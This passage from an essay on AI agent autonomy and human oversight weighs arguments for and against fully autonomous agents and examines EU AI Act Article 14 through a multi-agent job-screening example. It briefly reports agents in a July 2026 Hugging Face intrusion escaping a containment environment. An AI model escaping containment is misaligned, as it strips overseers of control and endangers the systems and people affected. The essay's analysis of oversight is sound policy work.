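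In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue against building the most autonomous systems. They rank systems by how much control passes from the user to the software, and the highest level is a system that can write and run new code without human constraints. They argue that the risk to people grows as people give up more control, and that some of the resulting harm can cost lives. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack, and people found the error by comparing several warning systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues favour agents that leave people some control.

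The case for autonomy within limits starts from the problems with human approval, since a tired reviewer who approves everything adds delay without improving safety. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for those that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact. They also advise against using an autonomous agent where a fixed workflow would do. Zhu and Cai's conditions for widening an agent's scope are compatible with this approach.

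The two positions overlap on much of what companies do today, but differ mainly on how far software limits can be trusted when nobody is watching. The Navier–Stokes project is evidence for limited autonomy, because the agents worked in isolation and a program could check the result. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence for the other position, because those agents escaped an environment meant to contain them.

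The argument against autonomy seems stronger when an action is irreversible, too fast for a person to judge and harmful in ways nobody can specify beforehand, because autonomy within limits needs a limit that someone can state and enforce. Commercial pressure may still favour the autonomous version. Reid and colleagues warn that arrangements without people may outcompete slower ones that include them, and that companies barely consider losses such as people's control over their own lives when they assess risk.

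### Article 14 and results that nobody sees

Suppose a company screens 500 job applications with three agents. The first extracts details from each CV, the second scores them, and the third sends a recruiter the best 20. Article 14 will apply to this system from December 2027. The recruiter can overrule any of the 20 recommendations. But if the first agent omitted an applicant's most recent job, that applicant may be left off the list, and nothing on the recruiter's screen will reveal the mistake.

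*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries when they enter use, fairly stable risks and a distinct role for each company involved. If three companies supply the three recruitment agents, each may know only its own part. Duties that depend on providers disclosing information do not solve this "many hands" problem.

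Nannini and colleagues look for a way to comply within the existing law. They argue that any technical standard for applying Article 14 to multi-step systems must address the oversight gap that autonomous execution creates. But they conclude that current high-risk agents cannot meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. When they wrote in April 2026, the relevant standards were still confidential drafts, and the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents.

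Neither analysis establishes that a person must see every intermediate result. Article 14 requires appropriate and proportionate oversight, so compliance depends largely on whether an overseer who sees only the final list can detect an anomaly. In the recruitment example, the company would have a stronger case if it recorded every handoff, let the recruiter reopen any application and had someone compare a sample of rejected CVs with the details extracted from them.

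Such a sample would be better at revealing a fault than at protecting each applicant. Suppose the first agent misread 24 of the 480 rejected CVs. A random check of 48 would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of the misread CVs, but on average would include only two or three. The other misread applicants would benefit only if the company then rechecked all the rejected applications.
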